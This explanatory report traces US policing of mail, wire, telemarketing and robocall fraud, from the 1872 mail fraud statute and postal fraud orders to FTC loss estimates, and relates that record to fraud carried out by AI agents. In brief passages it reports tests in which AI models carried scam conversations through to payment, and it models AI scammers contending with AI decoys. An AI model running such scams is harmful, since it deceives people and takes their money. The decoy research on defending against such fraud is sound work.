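# How governments policed mail, wire, telemarketing and robocall fraud, and what that record suggests for fraud by AI agents

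## Why does cheap communication help fraud, and what can enforcement change?

Mass fraud is the attempt to take money by deception through letters, telephone calls, text messages or online advertisements that go out in bulk to strangers. The US federal government has policed it since 1872, when Congress made it a crime to use the mail for a scheme to defraud, meaning a plan to take money or property by deception. Later laws covered fraud by wire, then telemarketing, then robocalls, which are calls that use an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice. The US Postal Inspection Service now investigates mail fraud, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sues over deceptive practices, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone companies, and the Justice Department prosecutes. Fraudsters' newest tool is the AI agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps,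 such as holding a conversation, with little human direction.

### The arithmetic of a mass fraud

A mass fraud keeps much the same accounts as a firm that sells by bulk mailing, except that it delivers nothing. Its profit is

profit = contacts × (response rate × average take − cost per contact) − expected penalty

The response rate is the share of contacted people who pay, and the average take is the average amount they lose. The expected penalty is the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it.

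The formula can be illustrated with invented numbers. If a caller places a million calls at 1 cent each and one person in 10,000 pays $500, the 100 victims pay $50,000 in total, the calls cost $10,000, and the caller keeps $40,000. Each call brings in an average of 5 cents and costs 1 cent.

If the same caller sent letters instead, at 50 cents each (also an invented price), the hundred victims would still bring in $50,000, but the postage would come to $500,000. At $500 per victim, a letter breaks even only if at least one recipient in 1,000 falls for the story, while a 1-cent call needs only one in 50,000. Cheap communication therefore increases the profit from existing frauds and also makes it profitable to use stories that almost nobody believes.

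A larger take per victim also lowers the success rate a fraud needs to break even. The average person who reported losing money to an investment fraud in 2025 lost more than $10,000, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to a congressional committee. A fraudster who took that much from each victim could pay 5 cents per contact and break even with one victim per 200,000 contacts. But frauds of this size seldom succeed in one call. They may need weeks of conversation, so their main expense is probably wages rather than call charges. AI could remove that expense, since AI models carried scam conversations all the way to payment in the tests in *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026).

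### Four things enforcement can change

A government can try to change each term of the formula. The average take is the hardest to change directly because it depends on the victim's savings and the fraudster's story. The other terms it can target are the cost per contact, access to the channel (which sets the number of contacts), the response rate and the expected penalty.

**Cost per contact.** In the example, another 4 cents per call removes the whole profit. Postage added a similar cost to mail fraud, though nobody designed it to do so. A charge on calls would have the same effect, but honest callers would pay it too. A pharmacy chain that places a million reminder calls would owe the same extra $40,000.

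Decoys, which are automated "victims" that answer fraudulent calls and keep the caller talking, raise costs more selectively. *Game of Phones* (2026) estimates that an AI decoy costs 10 to 30 cents per interaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each wasted conversation takes half an hour of a worker paid $5 an hour, or $2.50. Then 16,000 decoy conversations wipe out the $40,000 profit and cost the defender $1,600 to $4,800. But if the fraudster replaces the workers with AI at the same price as the decoys, those conversations cost the fraudster only $1,600 to $4,800, and at least $35,200 of profit remains.

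Decoys can still hurt automated fraud by exposing the accounts that receive the money. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between AI scammers and AI decoys in which the scammer must eventually reveal a "mule" account, a bank account used to receive stolen money. If a decoy reports the account, the scammer has to replace it. A scammer who mistakes a decoy for a victim may therefore lose the account, while one who wrongly drops a real victim loses one payment. In the simulations, the scammer's profit turns negative once decoys make up a large enough share of the people contacted. The model's payoffs are assumed, and the result has not been tested against real scammers, who could also move to channels with fewer decoys.

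**Access to the channel.** A post office can refuse to deliver a swindler's mail, and a telephone company can refuse to carry a caller's traffic. Partial blocking is less effective when blocked calls cost the caller nothing. In that case, blocking 90% of calls cuts the profit from $40,000 to $4,000, but the caller can recover it by dialling ten times as many numbers. If the caller pays for every attempt, blocking 80% eliminates the profit, because the remaining 20 victims bring in only the $10,000 that the calls cost.

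Fraudsters also need a payment channel to collect the money, and a bank that freezes a transfer in time prevents the loss. But fraudsters have many routes to choose from, so shutting one may move the fraud to another. The FTC told the committee that in 2025 text messages were the contact method people reported most often, while social media accounted for the largest reported losses, at over $2 billion.

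**Response rate.** Warnings, caller identification and bank staff who ask questions aim to make fewer people pay. In the example, the response rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 before the calls became unprofitable. Awareness of scams is already high. In a poll described in Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), 98% of Americans suspected that scammers had targeted them, and three in ten said they had lost money or information. Fraudsters also prepare for these measures. *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says* (Almazora, 2026) describes callers who pose as officials and coach victims on what to tell bank employees.

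**Expected penalty.** Suppose the caller faces a $1 million fine, with a 1% chance that an agency imposes it and a 1% chance that the caller then pays. The expected cost is $1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.01, or $100, which is 0.25% of the caller's $40,000 profit. A fine ten times as large raises the expected cost to only $1,000. Keeping the fine at $1 million but raising both chances to 20% raises it to $40,000, the entire profit. Offenders often leave such fines unpaid, so collecting fines matters as much as imposing them. Prison is harder to convert into dollars, but it also stops operators from making calls while they are locked up.

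### The powers governments use

Governments influence these terms through four kinds of legal power, which differ in who decides, how much proof they require and whom they apply to.

Criminal prosecution can lead to prison, the heaviest sanction, but it is usually slow and requires the Justice Department to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The FTC cannot prosecute, so it refers cases to criminal authorities through a liaison unit created in 2003. The FTC sued the business-coaching scheme 8 Figure Dream Lifestyle in 2019. Federal prosecutors later charged three ringleaders, and courts sentenced them in 2024 and 2025.

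Civil suits require less proof than criminal cases, only that the claim is more likely true than not. An agency such as the FTC or a state attorney general asks a court to stop the conduct, freeze assets or order refunds. The power to win refunds depends on statute. The FTC lost some of this power in 2021, when the Supreme Court curtailed its use of section 13(b) of the FTC Act to obtain money. Almazora reports that the agency is still asking Congress to restore that power.

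An agency can issue an administrative order without first winning a trial. For example, the Postmaster General used fraud orders to stop mail from reaching businesses found to be fraudulent, and the FCC uses forfeiture orders to demand penalties. Agencies can issue these orders quickly, but recipients may ignore them, and an agency may then need to go to court to collect any money.

Duties on intermediaries apply to the businesses a fraud must pass through, such as telephone companies, banks and payment processors. These duties are useful mainly because a caller abroad may be beyond the reach of a US court, while the company that connects the caller to American customers can be found and has money to lose. The FTC conceded to Congress that civil enforcement will not always dissuade people willing to commit crimes, and that action abroad is difficult and expensive. Some foreign courts allow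 no evidence-gathering before a complaint is filed, and many jurisdictions refuse to enforce judgments that involve civil penalties.

The FTC has prioritized action against American companies, and foreign companies with American branches, that unlawfully assist foreign schemes. In 2025 the British payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over allegations that it had given two technical-support schemes in Cyprus access to American customers' cards. The settlement also bars it from processing payments for telemarketers who sell technical support. The same year Walmart paid $10 million to settle a suit over money transfers that fraudsters had induced people to send from its stores (FTC, *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025*, 2025). Holding such companies responsible can limit fraudsters' access to payment systems and raise their costs. But a company cannot always tell a fraudulent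 customer from a legitimate one, and a strict duty may lead it to turn away both.

### How much fraud is there?

Ideally, we would judge each of these powers by comparing the amount of fraud before and after. The usual evidence is complaints. In 2025 consumers filed 3 million fraud reports with the FTC's Consumer Sentinel Network database and reported losing $15.9 billion, up from $12.8 billion in 2024. Reported losses have risen nearly 430% since 2020.

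Most victims never complain. In survey data the FTC cites, 4.8% of victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private complaints organisation). Devesh Raval, an economist at the agency, instead checked lists of actual victims from nine FTC cases to see who had filed a complaint. The share who had was 2.0% in cases with an average loss under $1,000 and 6.7% in cases with a higher average loss.

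Reporters from the Associated Press and the documentary programme FRONTLINE interviewed 58 fraud victims for an article in Fortune. Many said that friends had ridiculed them and police had been dismissive. Only one had recovered any money, through a settlement with her bank.

Dividing reported losses by the reporting rates gives an estimate of the true total. The FTC did this for 2024 under two assumptions about the largest losses, for which nobody has measured a reporting rate:

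| Size of loss | Reported losses, 2024 | If 6.7% of the largest losses reach the FTC | If all of the largest losses reach the FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $195.9 billion | $31.3 billion |

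(The FTC published the totals. The rows are calculated from its rates, and small gaps are due to rounding.) All of the difference between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion comes from the bottom band, losses of $10,000 or more, which holds 93% of reported dollars but only 13% of the people who reported a loss. All nine of Raval's cases had average losses below $10,000. News coverage tends to quote only the upper figure, but the lower one assumes that everyone who loses $10,000 or more reports it, which is surely false. The true figure is probably between the two, but the data don't show where.

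The FTC estimates that people aged 60 and over lost between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion to fraud in 2025, against about $3 billion that they reported, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). The Consumer Federation of America, a consumer group, multiplied the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2025 by 7.1 to get an estimate of $148.2 billion. That multiplier implies that about 14% of losses are reported, at least twice the rates Raval found. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, notes that the FBI collects reports of internet-based crime and the FTC collects reports of consumer scams more broadly, with some overlap, so adding their totals together would count some losses twice.

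A rise or fall in complaints may not reflect a rise or fall in fraud, because the number of complaints also depends on how many people know where to complain and how easy it is. Two economists found that the FTC's redesign of its reporting website substantially increased the number of reports, with the largest rise among older adults, according to the FTC. A publicity campaign could also raise complaints while reducing the number of victims. The FTC's database also grows when new data sources are added, and it gained 70 in 2025, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026). Fraud reports to the FTC rose by about 15% that year, while scam-related complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending and banking, rose 181% by the count of Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group. Both rates are unlikely to reflect the same underlying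 change in fraud.

Agencies mostly report what they did. The FTC's statement to Congress lists 40 law enforcement actions in fiscal year 2025, over 400 outreach events and 33.3 million views of its guidance pages. It also cites $1.8 billion in redress obtained for consumers. The agency returned a little over $311 million to consumers that year, though the two sums may come from different cases because money can take years to follow an order.

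In 2024 the FBI's Recovery Asset Team, which asks banks to freeze stolen funds, acted on 2,651 incidents and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake, or 72%. That is a high rate for the cases it took up, but the frozen money equals less than 3% of the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year. Conviction counts are also hard to interpret without knowing how much fraud there was. A rise from 100 to 200 in a year could mean that prosecutors became twice as effective, or that there was twice as much fraud to prosecute.

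## How did the Post Office come to police fraud?

The Post Office already employed investigators when Congress made mail fraud a crime, so the new law needed no new agency. Benjamin Franklin, who ran the colonial post, created the job of "surveyor" in 1772 to audit postal accounts and look into thefts, and in 1801 the title became "special agent". *A Chronology of the United States Postal Inspection Service* lists 18 of these agents in 1853, when their duties included reporting on the horses and stagecoaches that carried the mail. Lotteries led them to take on fraud after the Civil War.

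### A complaint about lottery swindles

American states had long raised money through lotteries, and swindlers imitated them by mail. In February 1866 Joseph Ware, the Post Office's solicitor (its senior lawyer), wrote to the Postmaster General about fraudulent lotteries and "gift enterprises", which took people's money in return for a promised prize. Norman Abrams (2021) quotes the letter at length in *Uncovering the Legislative Histories of the Early Mail Fraud Statutes*. Ware described a New York firm that collected the names of people in rural districts, mailed them circulars and received a large amount of money every day. When customers complained, the firm replied either that their money had never arrived or that the prize was already in the mail, so the customers blamed the Post Office. The postmaster at Brooklyn received hundreds of complaints, and answering them took up much of the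 clerks' time.

State law was little help because, Ware wrote, courts in most states could not convict someone for obtaining money by making a promise and then breaking it. He also saw that the swindlers depended on the mail as a cheap way to reach people, since they would otherwise have had to advertise in newspapers at considerable expense. He enclosed a draft bill that would let the Post Office detain letters sent to fictitious addresses and would make the frauds a crime.

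Two years later Congress made it unlawful to mail lottery circulars, but only after striking the criminal penalty from the bill. Abrams suspects that lottery supporters were responsible. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *History of the Mail Fraud Statute* attributes the law's failure to vague wording and to an 1836 law that set harsh penalties for postal workers who unlawfully detained letters. A committee of postal officials that included Ware reviewed the law in 1870 and blamed the lack of penalties, which it said made the law "practically inoperative". The committee wanted Congress to use its full power against lottery swindlers.

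### The law of 1872

In June 1870 Representative Farnsworth of Illinois introduced a bill to rewrite the whole code of postal laws. His committee had added a new crime, using the mail in a scheme to defraud, and published no report explaining why.

The House barely discussed the new crime. On 7 December 1870, during a debate on the lottery section, Representative Brooks of New York persuaded members to remove postmasters' power to detain lottery letters, arguing that it would expose private correspondence to espionage. Another member then moved to delete the section because nothing was left to enforce it. Farnsworth defended it and said in passing that the new fraud provisions would stop "thieves, forgers, and rapscallions generally" in the big cities from fleecing people in the country. The House kept the section and, on Brooks's motion, added a criminal penalty.

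Congress enacted the code on 8 June 1872, with the mail fraud crime as section 301. A prosecutor had to prove that

- the defendant had devised, or intended to devise, a scheme to defraud;
- the plan was to carry it out by opening correspondence with someone through the post, or by getting that person to write first;
- the defendant had put a letter into the post, or taken one out, in order to execute the scheme.

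An inspector who could prove the plan and one letter did not need to find a victim who had lost money. However, the penalties were light, with a fine of up to $500 and up to 18 months in prison. One indictment could charge at most three offences from the same six months, and the court gave a single sentence for all of them, which had to reflect how far the scheme had abused the postal system.

That last instruction is central to a dispute about what Congress wanted. Scholars long held that the law had no recorded history beyond Farnsworth's remark. Ellen Podgor, for example, wrote in 1992 that it "generated no congressional debate". Abrams pieced together the 1866 letter, the 1870 committee report and the rest of the House debate, and concluded that Congress meant mainly to protect the postal system. The swindles damaged the Post Office's reputation, took up its time with complaints, sent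 its carriers looking for people who did not exist, and gave it more circulars to carry, though the swindlers had paid postage on them.

The wording of the act supports Abrams. Section 301 described an offender as someone "so misusing the post-office establishment", and the note in the margin used similar words. His view of which purpose came first has less support. No document explains why the committee added the crime, and he concedes that Ware's part in drafting it is speculation. Ware had asked for a law to protect the people as well as the department, and Farnsworth spoke of country people losing money. Prosecutors also never had to prove that the Post Office had suffered. It seems safest to say that Congress had both aims. The postal aim mattered in practice because it gave a federal department its own reason to assign staff to frauds that were otherwise the states' business.

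Lotteries soon stopped appearing in mail fraud cases. Under the separate lottery section, prosecutors only had to show that someone had mailed lottery material, which was much easier than proving a scheme to defraud. From 1876, that section covered even lotteries that were legal in their own states.

### Two revisions, 1889 and 1909

The "green goods" or "sawdust" swindle was one mass-mailing fraud that remained. A circular offered excellent counterfeit money at a discount, and customers who sent real money received a box of sawdust, bricks or strips of green paper. Victims rarely reported it because they feared prosecution themselves, according to the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 1*. Even so, inspector Anthony Comstock told his superiors he had received more than 1,500 complaints in a year and a half. The swindlers gave false names, and their mail went from one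 bar or cigar store to another until an assistant collected it.

A bill before Congress would have banned offers of "imitation" money. Comstock objected that hardly any circulars used such a word. Instead, they advertised "green articles", "paper goods" or "queer coin". Congress passed the version he preferred, which added much of this slang to the mail fraud law, including "green cigars". It also made it a crime to run such a scheme through the mail under a false name or address.

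The new text also solved a problem of proof. Previously, a man accused of selling counterfeit money could claim that he had only been swindling his customers, and a man accused of swindling could claim that he really had counterfeit money to sell. Neither defense worked once both were crimes under the same section. The list of slang stayed in the law until 1948, long after the swindle had peaked, while the general phrase "scheme or artifice to defraud" did not need updating.

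By the early twentieth century many frauds began with a newspaper advertisement. In *United States v. Smith*, a judge threw out the charge because the law required the defendant to have opened the correspondence by post, and the defendant had first reached the victim through a newspaper. A commission revising the federal criminal laws recommended dropping that requirement. It also cut the instruction to match the sentence to the abuse of the mail, without giving a reason. Congress adopted both changes in 1909 and raised the maximum penalty to a $1,000 fine and five years in prison. The new text expressly covered false promises, a gap in state law that Ware had complained about 43 years earlier.

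From then on, the mail only had to play some part in carrying out the fraud. Abrams found no sign that legislators knew they were turning a postal law into a general federal law against fraud. Congress later used the same design for wire fraud.

### How an inspector made a case

The number of investigators grew slowly, from 63 in 1874 to 75 in 1888 and more than 600 by 1939. They were first called special agents, but by 1888 Congress had renamed them post office inspectors to distinguish them from the "special agents" of railway and stagecoach companies.

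The New York Times' *Postal Raids Show Vast Stock Frauds* (1910) describes two of their cases. Burr Brothers, a firm in New York's Flatiron Building, had spent three years selling shares in oil and mining companies, most of which had failed. Postal officials estimated that the firm had taken in $13 million to $15 million in cash. Hundreds of buyers had complained. An inspector named Kincaid swore a complaint that relied on one of them, Joseph Lovelace of Massachusetts. The firm had written to Lovelace that an oil well was producing 5,000 barrels a month. On 21 November 1910, Kincaid, his colleagues and city detectives used a warrant to arrest three of the firm's officers and seized its books. A federal commissioner set bail at $10,000 each, and about 30 employees went before the grand jury, which decides whether to indict.

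The inspectors dated the fraud on Lovelace to 30 March, nearly eight months before the arrests, and the firm sold shares throughout that time. For the second raid, on the Continental Wireless company, eight inspectors from other districts joined the New York men and followed the business as far as the Pacific coast. In the company's offices they found that it had recently posted 100,000 circulars in a single day.

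Inspectors also laid traps. Robert Sharp, the chief inspector, told the journalist Frank Carpenter (1911) about a man who tried to sell him $4,000 of stock in a fake mine. Sharp had a $4,000 draft on a nonexistent bank waiting in Chicago, and his men arrested the seller when he came for it. Sharp's office kept a cross-referenced card index of known swindlers, so it could follow a man from a fake rubber plantation to a fake mine. Swindlers kept "sucker lists" of people who had paid before, graded by how easily they could be fooled.

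### The campaign of 1910 to 1912

The Burr and Continental raids were part of a campaign by Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock, who had appointed Sharp, reorganised the force and moved inspectors between its 15 divisions. The department had relied on fraud orders, which cut off a firm's mail without a trial, but Hitchcock said that promoters reopened under new names, and he now wanted arrests. Sharp said that politicians used to press the department to ease up whenever it arrested a well-connected man, but that this had stopped.

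The campaign did put rich men in prison. John Mabray and nine members of his gang, which had made about $5 million by luring people into betting on fixed prize fights, were sentenced to two years. A Seattle land dealer who had made about $7 million got a little over two years. Sharp claimed that smaller swindlers were closing their offices out of fear.

The department's loss estimates are too inconsistent to confirm that. In November 1910 Hitchcock said that the 78 frauds his inspectors had dealt with that year had taken more than $100 million over five years, or about $20 million a year. In April 1912 the Wanganui Herald, a New Zealand paper, reported in *£20000,000 A Year* (1912) that he put the yearly loss at £20 million, about $97 million at the exchange rate then. In July the New Zealand Times' *Getting Rich Quick* (1912) gave $120 million a year and a thousand arrests in the past fiscal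 year. Fraud probably didn't grow sixfold during a crackdown. The first figure covered only the schemes that inspectors had broken up, while the later ones seem to cover all mail swindles, by a method that neither newspaper explained.

### Arrests and convictions

Annual reports give a more consistent record of the inspectors' output. Post Office Department (1918) covers the year to June 1917, and the department's *Annual Report of the Postmaster General* (1935) covers the year to June 1934. The 1937 figures come from the Inspection Service's history.

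| Year | Fraud cases | Fraud arrests | Fraud convictions | Arrests for all postal crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 4,102 opened | 697 | – | 3,074 |
| 1934 | – | 837 | 636 | 3,728 |
| 1937 | 6,249 investigated | 927 | 638 | – |

Fraud accounted for 23% of arrests in 1917 and 22% in 1934. Most of the rest were for crimes against the mail itself, such as theft, post office burglary and embezzlement. In 1937 inspectors obtained about one conviction for every ten fraud investigations.

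The convictions varied greatly in importance. In 1934 two inspectors secured 176 convictions in a few localities where residents habitually paid mail-order firms with worthless cheques. A campaign against Texas oil-stock promoters, who had taken an estimated $26 million from the public, led to 104. Those promoters were sentenced to more than 250 years in prison, an average of about two and a half years each. Their fines totalled $6,000, roughly 0.02% of what they had taken. Texas was a persistent problem, and in the 1920s Time magazine had reported an inspectors' estimate that oil-stock promoters there took more than $100 million in five years.

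Some frauds could continue without the people who started them. Around 1917 a promoter offered silk petticoats for 10 cents to anyone who would write to a set number of friends and persuade each of them to do the same. He fled before inspectors could arrest him, but the chain letters kept circulating. Soon 25,000 letters a day were arriving from all over the country, each with money inside, and stopping them took a lot of publicity.

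### Comstock and the other missions

Comstock, who had steered the 1889 revision, got his post through his campaign against obscenity, not fraud. The 1872 code already banned obscene publications from the mail. In 1873 Comstock successfully lobbied Congress for a stronger law, and the Post Office then made him a special agent with federal powers to enforce it. He kept his job as agent of the New York Society for the Suppression of Vice, a private body that he had helped to found and that wanted more such laws.

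Once Congress had a force that policed the mail, it could give that force other missions the same way, by banning more things from the mail. In 1917 it banned liquor advertisements addressed to places where local law forbade them, and wartime writing that it considered disloyal. A 1932 law covered extortion letters, although inspectors had already pursued the "Black Hand", a secret society that threatened Italian immigrants by post, in 1909. Child pornography became a larger part of inspectors' work after 1984.

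It is hard to show that obscenity work took much away from fraud work. Comstock handled both, and in 1934 inspectors made 140 arrests for obscene mail against 837 for fraud. Running the post office took far more of inspectors' time. Of the 96,515 investigations they completed that year, 32,880 were routine inspections of post offices. Fraud accounted for at most 5,469, or 6%, and that figure includes obscenity and other prohibited mail because the report groups some fraud cases with them. Inspectors also chose sites for more than 200 federal buildings and investigated over 1,000 small post offices where postmasters were suspected of mailing eggs and other produce to raise their pay.

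Meanwhile, inspectors fell behind on fraud cases. Of those opened after 1 February 1934, they had investigated 508 by the end of June and had not started 528. The department asked for at least 50 more inspectors but said it needed them largely for economy drives and other special investigations.

### The record since 1986

After the Second World War, inspectors faced frauds that changed names faster than courts could act against them. The U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *The Ages of Fraud Part 2* gives the example of Nels Irwin, who in 1953 was running more than 44 "companies" that sold work-at-home schemes. Inspectors estimated that he had made over $3 million in six years.

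Consistent figures for prosecutions begin in 1986. TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, obtains Justice Department case records. Its report *Federal Prosecutions Resulting from U.S. Postal Service Investigations Hit Record Low* (2020) counts 3,647 prosecutions in fiscal 1986, 2,745 in 2000, 2,444 in 2010 and 1,758 in 2019. In the first ten months of fiscal 2020 there were 1,200, a pace of 1,440 a year. The pandemic closed many courts that spring, but prosecutions were running below the previous year's level before it began.

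Fraud accounted for 30.3% of the 2020 prosecutions with a known lead charge. Crimes against the mail, chiefly theft, made up 34.3%, and drug trafficking 21.3%. That is about 308 fraud cases in ten months, or 370 a year. Inspectors obtained 636 fraud convictions in 1934, when the country had well under half as many people. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts prosecutions and the other convictions, and much fraud has since moved to telephones and the internet, where other agencies often lead. Still, fraud prosecutions led by postal inspectors have not kept up with the population.

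The Inspection Service reported 4,995 convictions for fiscal 2019, almost three times the 1,758 prosecutions counted by TRAC. TRAC counts only the year's new federal prosecutions in which the Justice Department lists the Postal Service as the lead investigator. The Inspection Service's annual report did not separate the cases it led from those it only assisted. It may also have included state convictions, which would not appear in the federal records, and some convictions must have come from charges filed in earlier years.

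Neither total is a good measure of fraud enforcement. Mail theft accounted for 2,067 of the agency's 4,995 convictions and illegal drugs for 2,063, which leaves 865 for everything else it investigates, including fraud. Fox Business' *5 USPS crimes investigated by postal inspectors* gives 4,728 arrests and 4,103 convictions for another recent year, again combining fraud, theft and robbery.

Case counts also don't show how much money a single investigation can recover. In 2017, after postal inspectors and the Justice Department investigated them, the money-transfer companies Western Union and MoneyGram agreed to return almost $600 million to people who had wired money to foreign swindlers. Many of the victims had been paying for prizes in fake lotteries.

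## Could the Post Office stop a fraud without a conviction?

The Post Office could stop a fraud without a conviction by refusing to deliver its mail. The Postmaster General did this by issuing fraud orders, which at first covered only registered letters and postal money orders, two common ways to send money safely. In 1890 Congress rewrote the law to cover any lottery and any scheme for getting money through the mail by false pretences. The orders still didn't cover banknotes or cheques sent in ordinary letters until 1895, when Congress extended the power to all mail.

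### From complaint to returned letter

An order usually went through these steps:

1. A customer or a competitor complained to the department.
2. An inspector investigated and, if the evidence seemed strong enough, recommended a fraud order.
3. The department's lawyers sent the business a list of charges, through the local postmaster, with a date for a hearing in Washington.
4. The business gave its side at the hearing.
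5. The Postmaster General decided. The law required only "evidence satisfactory to him" and did not mention a hearing.
6. The local postmaster stamped "fraudulent" on every letter that arrived for the business and sent it back. Letters with no sender's name went to the dead letter office, the only part of the department whose staff could open them without a search warrant, according to Linn's Stamp News.
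7. The postmaster refused to pay money orders made out to the business, and the people who had bought them could claim refunds.

The order blocked only incoming mail, but that was enough because victims needed an address to send their money to, even if the swindler changed the story, the printer or the mailing list. An order also returned any money already in the post, which a prison sentence did not do.

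An order stopping a company's mail also worked quickly. The Postmaster General signed one against a Chicago company called the Public Clearing House on 10 November 1902. Its mail stopped on 13 November, and its business then practically ceased. By contrast, the Burr Brothers arrests came nearly eight months after the fraud they were based on.

The Post Office Department used fraud orders sparingly. In the year to June 1917, inspectors recommended them in 132 cases and referred 40 more cases to the Solicitor. The department did not report how many orders followed. Even if all 172 cases had led to orders, that would have been about 4% of the fraud cases opened that year.

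But the threat of an order also led some businesses to agree to close, and the department often dropped its case in return. In nearly all of these settlements, the business told its postmaster to treat its mail as refused, so the letters still went back to their senders. The department could make an otherwise sound business drop its fraudulent practices and let it continue.

### What the courts allowed

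In February 1896 the Postmaster General signed an order against the Southern Mutual Investment Company of Lexington, Kentucky, and its officers, after deciding that they were running a lottery. Five days later he signed another against the company's secretary, T. B. Hoover, as an individual. Hoover then stopped receiving any letters, including those from family and friends. He sued, claiming among other things that the lost mail had ruined a $45,000 loan he was arranging for a client.

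In *Hoover v. McChesney* (1897), sometimes described as a ruling against fraud orders, the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Kentucky accepted one such order and rejected another. Judge Barr treated the order against the company as valid, because a company set up to run an illegal business could be presumed to receive illegal mail. He found the order against Hoover unconstitutional. Because the Post Office was a monopoly that people's livelihoods depended on, he considered a citizen's use of it a kind of property that the government could not take without due process of law. He also found that withholding sealed letters without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures.

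Barr compared the order to a rule about whisky. Officials could seize an illegal still, but he thought it would be quite different for Congress to let them bar a particular man from lawful distilling because they were satisfied that he had once distilled illegally.

The next important case involved the American School of Magnetic Healing in Nevada, Missouri, which taught that the mind causes much illness and can cure it. The school treated many of its patients by letter and said it received about 3,000 letters and between $1,000 and $1,600 a day. After complaints that the school blamed on competitors, its representatives went to Washington for a hearing. They lost, and on 15 May 1900 the Postmaster General signed a fraud order.

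The postmaster at Nevada held everything addressed to the school or to its manager, J. H. Kelly, including Kelly's social letters. By the time the school sued, he was holding about 25,000 letters containing at least $10,000, and he planned to start stamping them "fraudulent" on 28 May. At the rate of income the school claimed, a month without mail would have cost it $30,000 to $48,000.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the school in *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902). It held that the law covered only fraud provable as an ordinary fact. The Court considered how far the mind can heal the body a matter of opinion, with "no exact standard of absolute truth" to test it against. It also held that judges could block an order that went beyond the statute.

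The Court had to assume, without deciding, that everything the school said about itself was true, because the government had argued that the suit should fail even if it was. The postmaster could still try to prove at trial that the school was a fraud in practice. But after the ruling, a seller of cures was safer making a claim that nobody could test than one that a chemist could disprove.

Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the power itself in *Public Clearing House v. Coyne* (1904). Public Clearing House, a Chicago company, collected money for a "League of Equity", whose members paid $3 to join and $1 a month for five years. A member who had paid $60 in dues would get $900 if the league grew at fifteen to one. That money came only from newer members' dues, so paying each member took about fifteen new members, and paying each of those took fifteen more. Starting from the league's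 5,000 or so members, four rounds would take more than 250 million people, about three times the US population at the time.

The league's two predecessors had collected $137,390 from about 13,784 members. The managers took about $36,000 for expenses and pay. Between 600 and 700 members shared the rest, and more than 10,000 received nothing.

The Court held that due process did not always require a judge to act first, as long as people could go to court afterwards. It also rejected the objection that had persuaded Barr, holding that once a business was running a fraudulent scheme, the department could presume that its letters concerned the scheme, even if a few did not. The Postmaster General had called the league a scheme to get money by false pretences, while the lower court had found it to be a lottery. The Supreme Court let the order stand because the statute covered both.

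### Holding mail before a hearing

The Supreme Court had approved orders that came after a hearing, but a swindler could keep collecting money until the hearing took place. In August 1907 the department tried to prevent this. On the day it sent charges to a St Louis seller of groceries and medicines, it told the postmaster to hold all the seller's mail until the hearing, 45 days later.

The firm advertised for branch managers at $1,800 a year plus commission and asked each for a $1,000 deposit. The government said that the goods were so poor or overpriced that managers could not meet their sales targets, and that the firm then kept their deposits. A federal judge, McPherson (1907), said that if the government was right, this was a very old swindle. But he ruled that no statute let the department hold mail for six weeks before deciding the case.

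McPherson still defended fraud orders strongly. If the department had to wait for the courts, he wrote, swindlers would go on using the mail until they had "become wealthy by crime". But his own ruling allowed a firm that took in as much as the healing school to collect between $45,000 and $72,000 in 45 days.

### The People's United States Bank

The most bitterly disputed orders were against Edward Gardner Lewis, a St Louis magazine publisher. Lewis had founded the People's United States Bank, which operated by mail and had 65,000 stockholders in every state and territory. On 6 July 1905 Postmaster General George Cortelyou ordered the St Louis post office to return the bank's mail marked "fraudulent".

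Within two weeks the bank was under the control of a receiver, an official who takes over a failed firm and sells its assets. Press reports collected in *People's United States Bank (St Louis, MO)* predicted that the stockholders would lose more than $600,000 even if the receiver did as well as he hoped. A bank examiner expected them to get back no more than half their money, a loss of $1,217,500, or about $19 each. Lewis insisted that the bank had been solvent and could have paid every depositor in full.

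It is hard to tell from the losses who was right. If the bank was already unsound, the order stopped it from taking in more money. But a bank that works by post cannot survive without mail, so the order would have ruined even a sound one, and a forced sale of its assets could then have produced the losses that seemed to justify the order.

The way the department decided the case added to the doubt. The bank said the only evidence against it was secret reports by inspectors, which the department refused to show it at the hearing. The department replied that Cortelyou had considered the evidence on both sides and that the bank was a fraud. A federal court dismissed the bank's suit in July 1907.

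In *People's United States Bank v. Gilson* (1908), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit then set out when judges could overrule the Postmaster General in such cases. If some evidence supported an order and the case was doubtful, his view of the facts was final. Judges could step in if he had misread the law, had no evidence, or had made a gross mistake. By then the bank had been closed for nearly three years, so winning the case could not have revived it.

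The House asked for an explanation, which became the House Committee on Post Office and Post Roads' *People's United States Bank* (1906). A later House inquiry called Cortelyou as a witness. According to a newspaper report, *Cortelyou on Witness Stand*, he testified that Frank Madden, one of his senior officials, had refused to issue fraud orders against Lewis, so Cortelyou issued them himself in 1905 and 1907. He also denied any outside influence. Madden had since become Lewis's lawyer, which makes it harder to know how much weight to give his refusal. The inquiry's record is at least 9,741 pages long, based on the final page number of the House Committee on Expenditures in the Post Office Department's *Lewis Publishing Company, complainant's summing up* (1912).

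### For and against

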